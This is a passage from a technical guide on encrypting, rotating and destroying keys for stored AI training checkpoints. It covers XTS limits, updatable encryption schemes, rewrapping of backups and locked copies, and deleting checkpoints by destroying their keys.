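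AES-XTS has limits on the size of each data unit and on the total data encrypted under one key. NIST's approval allows at most 2²⁰ blocks, or 16 MiB, in one sector or other data unit, far more than a 4,096-byte disk sector holds. The limit on total data is less strict. IEEE 1619, the standard that defines XTS, has traditionally advised against using one key for much more than a terabyte if users want the strongest security guarantee.

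Beyond that, the guarantee weakens gradually. After n blocks, the chance that two of them match inside the cipher is about n²/2¹²⁹. For 1.4 PB, that is one in 90 billion, and a match would reveal only a relation between two blocks. Still, a full 61 TB drive under one key is well beyond a terabyte, and a training host writes that much to its local volume in half a day. fscrypt avoids the issue by giving each file its own key. Teams that must follow NIST's rules should check the final version of its draft update.

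### Updatable encryption

When the training program encrypts its own checkpoints, changing the key normally means sending every shard from the store to a trusted host for re-encryption and back. The store could re-encrypt the shards itself if it had both the old and new keys, but the storage operator could then read the weights. Updatable encryption lets the store switch the shards to a new key without being able to decrypt them.

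Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues, in *Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes*, explain the basic method with a function F that turns a key and a position into random-looking numbers. The program encrypts block mᵢ by adding the function's output:

cᵢ = mᵢ + F(k, i)

F has a special property: F(k₁, i) + F(k₂, i) = F(k₁ + k₂, i). To change the key from k to k′, the team sends the store an update token, Δ = k′ − k. The store computes:

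cᵢ + F(Δ, i) = mᵢ + F(k, i) + F(k′ − k, i) = mᵢ + F(k′, i)

The result is the same block encrypted under the new key, and the store has never had k, k′ or mᵢ. AES doesn't have this property, so these schemes need slower mathematical operations.

Everspaugh and colleagues built a complete scheme, ReCrypt, which adds protection against tampering and keeps the token from exposing the data key. Their prototype changed keys at about 116 kB/s. At that rate, one 14 GB shard would take 34 hours, and the archive would take about 140 days even with 1,000 copies of the program running at once.

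Boneh and colleagues replaced ReCrypt's elliptic-curve arithmetic with a function based on the Ring Learning with Errors problem and reported a speedup of more than 200 times. If re-encryption gets the full speedup, a shard would take ten minutes and the archive about 17 hours on 1,000 processes. Ordinary AES would need nine seconds per shard on one core. The faster scheme makes ciphertexts 32 percent larger than ReCrypt's, which would add almost 450 TB to the archive. An attacker may be able to learn how many times a ciphertext has changed keys, but this hardly matters for checkpoints, whose timestamps are already readable.

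Their other scheme uses ordinary authenticated encryption and approaches the speed of AES. At each key change, the store adds another layer of encryption. A reader has to remove every layer, so decryption slows with each change, and the team storing the file has to set the maximum number of changes when it first encrypts it. In their tests, this scheme beat the others in both speed and size for up to 20 changes, and in speed alone for up to 50. With annual changes, 20 would cover 20 years, which is longer than most checkpoints are kept. But after 20 changes, a shard that one core could originally decrypt in 4.7 seconds would take more than a minute and a half.

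With updatable encryption, the store still has to read and write 1.4 PB, which takes 39 hours at 10 GB/s. The scheme reduces network traffic and keeps plaintext off trusted hosts, but these benefits matter less for a training cluster, which has a fast connection to its store and hosts that handle plaintext weights anyway. Boneh and colleagues point out that the customer has to trust the store to discard the old ciphertext. A storage operator who secretly keeps it can read it if the old key ever leaks.

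No major object store appears to offer updatable encryption. KSS, a faster scheme from Everspaugh and colleagues, seems more useful in practice. It splits the data key into two shares, stores one in the wrapped header and the other with the ciphertext, and changes both during rewrapping. Unwrapping only the headers then doesn't reveal the data keys, which would stop the thief who copies a few megabytes of wrapped keys and returns later for the ciphertext. KSS has almost no effect on speed, but it doesn't change the data key itself, so a thief who has recovered that key can still use it after rewrapping.

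### Backups and locked copies

Rewrapping the main archive doesn't change copies elsewhere. In a versioned bucket, UpdateObjectEncryption changes only the current version unless the request names another one. It also doesn't update replicas in other buckets, so the team has to update those separately. Offline key backups still contain the old wrapped keys.

The old wrapping key has to remain available until no copy of the data depends on it. AWS's *Rotate keys manually* therefore warns customers who switch to a new KMS key to keep the original enabled. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys used for Amazon EBS encryption* explains that KMS keeps old key material so that customers can still use earlier cloud block volumes and snapshots.

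Locked copies can keep an old key in use for years. S3 Object Lock protects against ransomware by preventing anyone from deleting or overwriting an object version during a set period, but UpdateObjectEncryption also fails on locked objects. In governance mode, an administrator with the right permission can remove the lock, rewrap the key and lock the object again, but nobody can do this in compliance mode. If a team locks its backups for a year in compliance mode and the wrapping key leaks a month later, those backups depend on the leaked key for another 11 months. The team can make new locked copies under a new key, but the old ones remain, so it has to keep anyone with the leaked key from accessing them.

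Retiring a wrapping key therefore works best in this order:

1. Create the new key and switch all new writes to it.
2. Rewrap the archive, its older versions, its replicas and the backups.
3. Disable the old key without deleting it, and watch for reads that fail.
4. Restore a checkpoint from each type of backup.
5. Delete the old key once no copy worth keeping needs it.

Disabling is reversible, which makes step 3 a cheap test. Google Cloud recommends the same check of service logs before destroying a key version.

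Deleting a key can also defeat locked storage, because the ciphertext stays in place but nobody can read it. Google Cloud refuses to destroy a key version while that version protects an object with an unexpired retention period or a hold. AWS relies on a waiting period, during which the customer can cancel the deletion. Someone should therefore receive an alert whenever anyone schedules a wrapping key for deletion, and very few people should have permission to schedule one.

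### Deleting checkpoints by destroying their keys

Ordinary deletion is enough for most checkpoints from the example run, and S3 doesn't charge for it. Destroying a key is more useful when copies of a checkpoint remain in places the team can't easily clean, such as locked backups, replicas, tapes and the spare areas of flash drives. As with erasing a drive, destroying the only key makes all these copies unreadable at once.

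The key hierarchy described so far has no key that can be destroyed to erase just one checkpoint. Deleting a shard's wrapped data key from the live archive leaves the copy in a backup intact. Destroying the run's wrapping key would make every copy of the checkpoint unreadable, but it would also make the other 99 checkpoints unreadable.

A checkpoint key between the two levels solves this. The run's wrapping key wraps 100 checkpoint keys, and each checkpoint key wraps the data keys of its 1,000 shards. Destroying one checkpoint key makes that checkpoint's 14 TB unreadable in every copy. The team can also create a separate KMS key for each checkpoint it intends to keep. At $1 each, 100 keys cost $100 a month, and AWS doesn't charge for customer-managed keys while they await deletion.

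If the team stores the wrapped checkpoint keys in its own database instead, it can delete one immediately, but backups may still contain the key until they expire. Keeping backups for only a few days completes the deletion sooner but gives the team less time to notice that someone deleted the wrong key. Several live copies of the database protect against hardware failure but not against an accidental deletion.

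If the offline recovery key wraps every shard's data key, anyone who has it can still open a checkpoint the team thought it had destroyed. The recovery key should wrap the checkpoint keys instead, and the team should store those wrapped copies where it can delete them too.

Cloud services deliberately make it difficult to destroy a key immediately. AWS imposes a waiting period, and Azure requires soft delete and purge protection for keys that protect storage accounts, so a deleted key stays recoverable for a time. A team in a hurry can disable the key at once and let the deletion finish later. Before relying on this procedure, the team should destroy the key for a test checkpoint and confirm that the checkpoint can't be restored from any backup, even with the recovery key.
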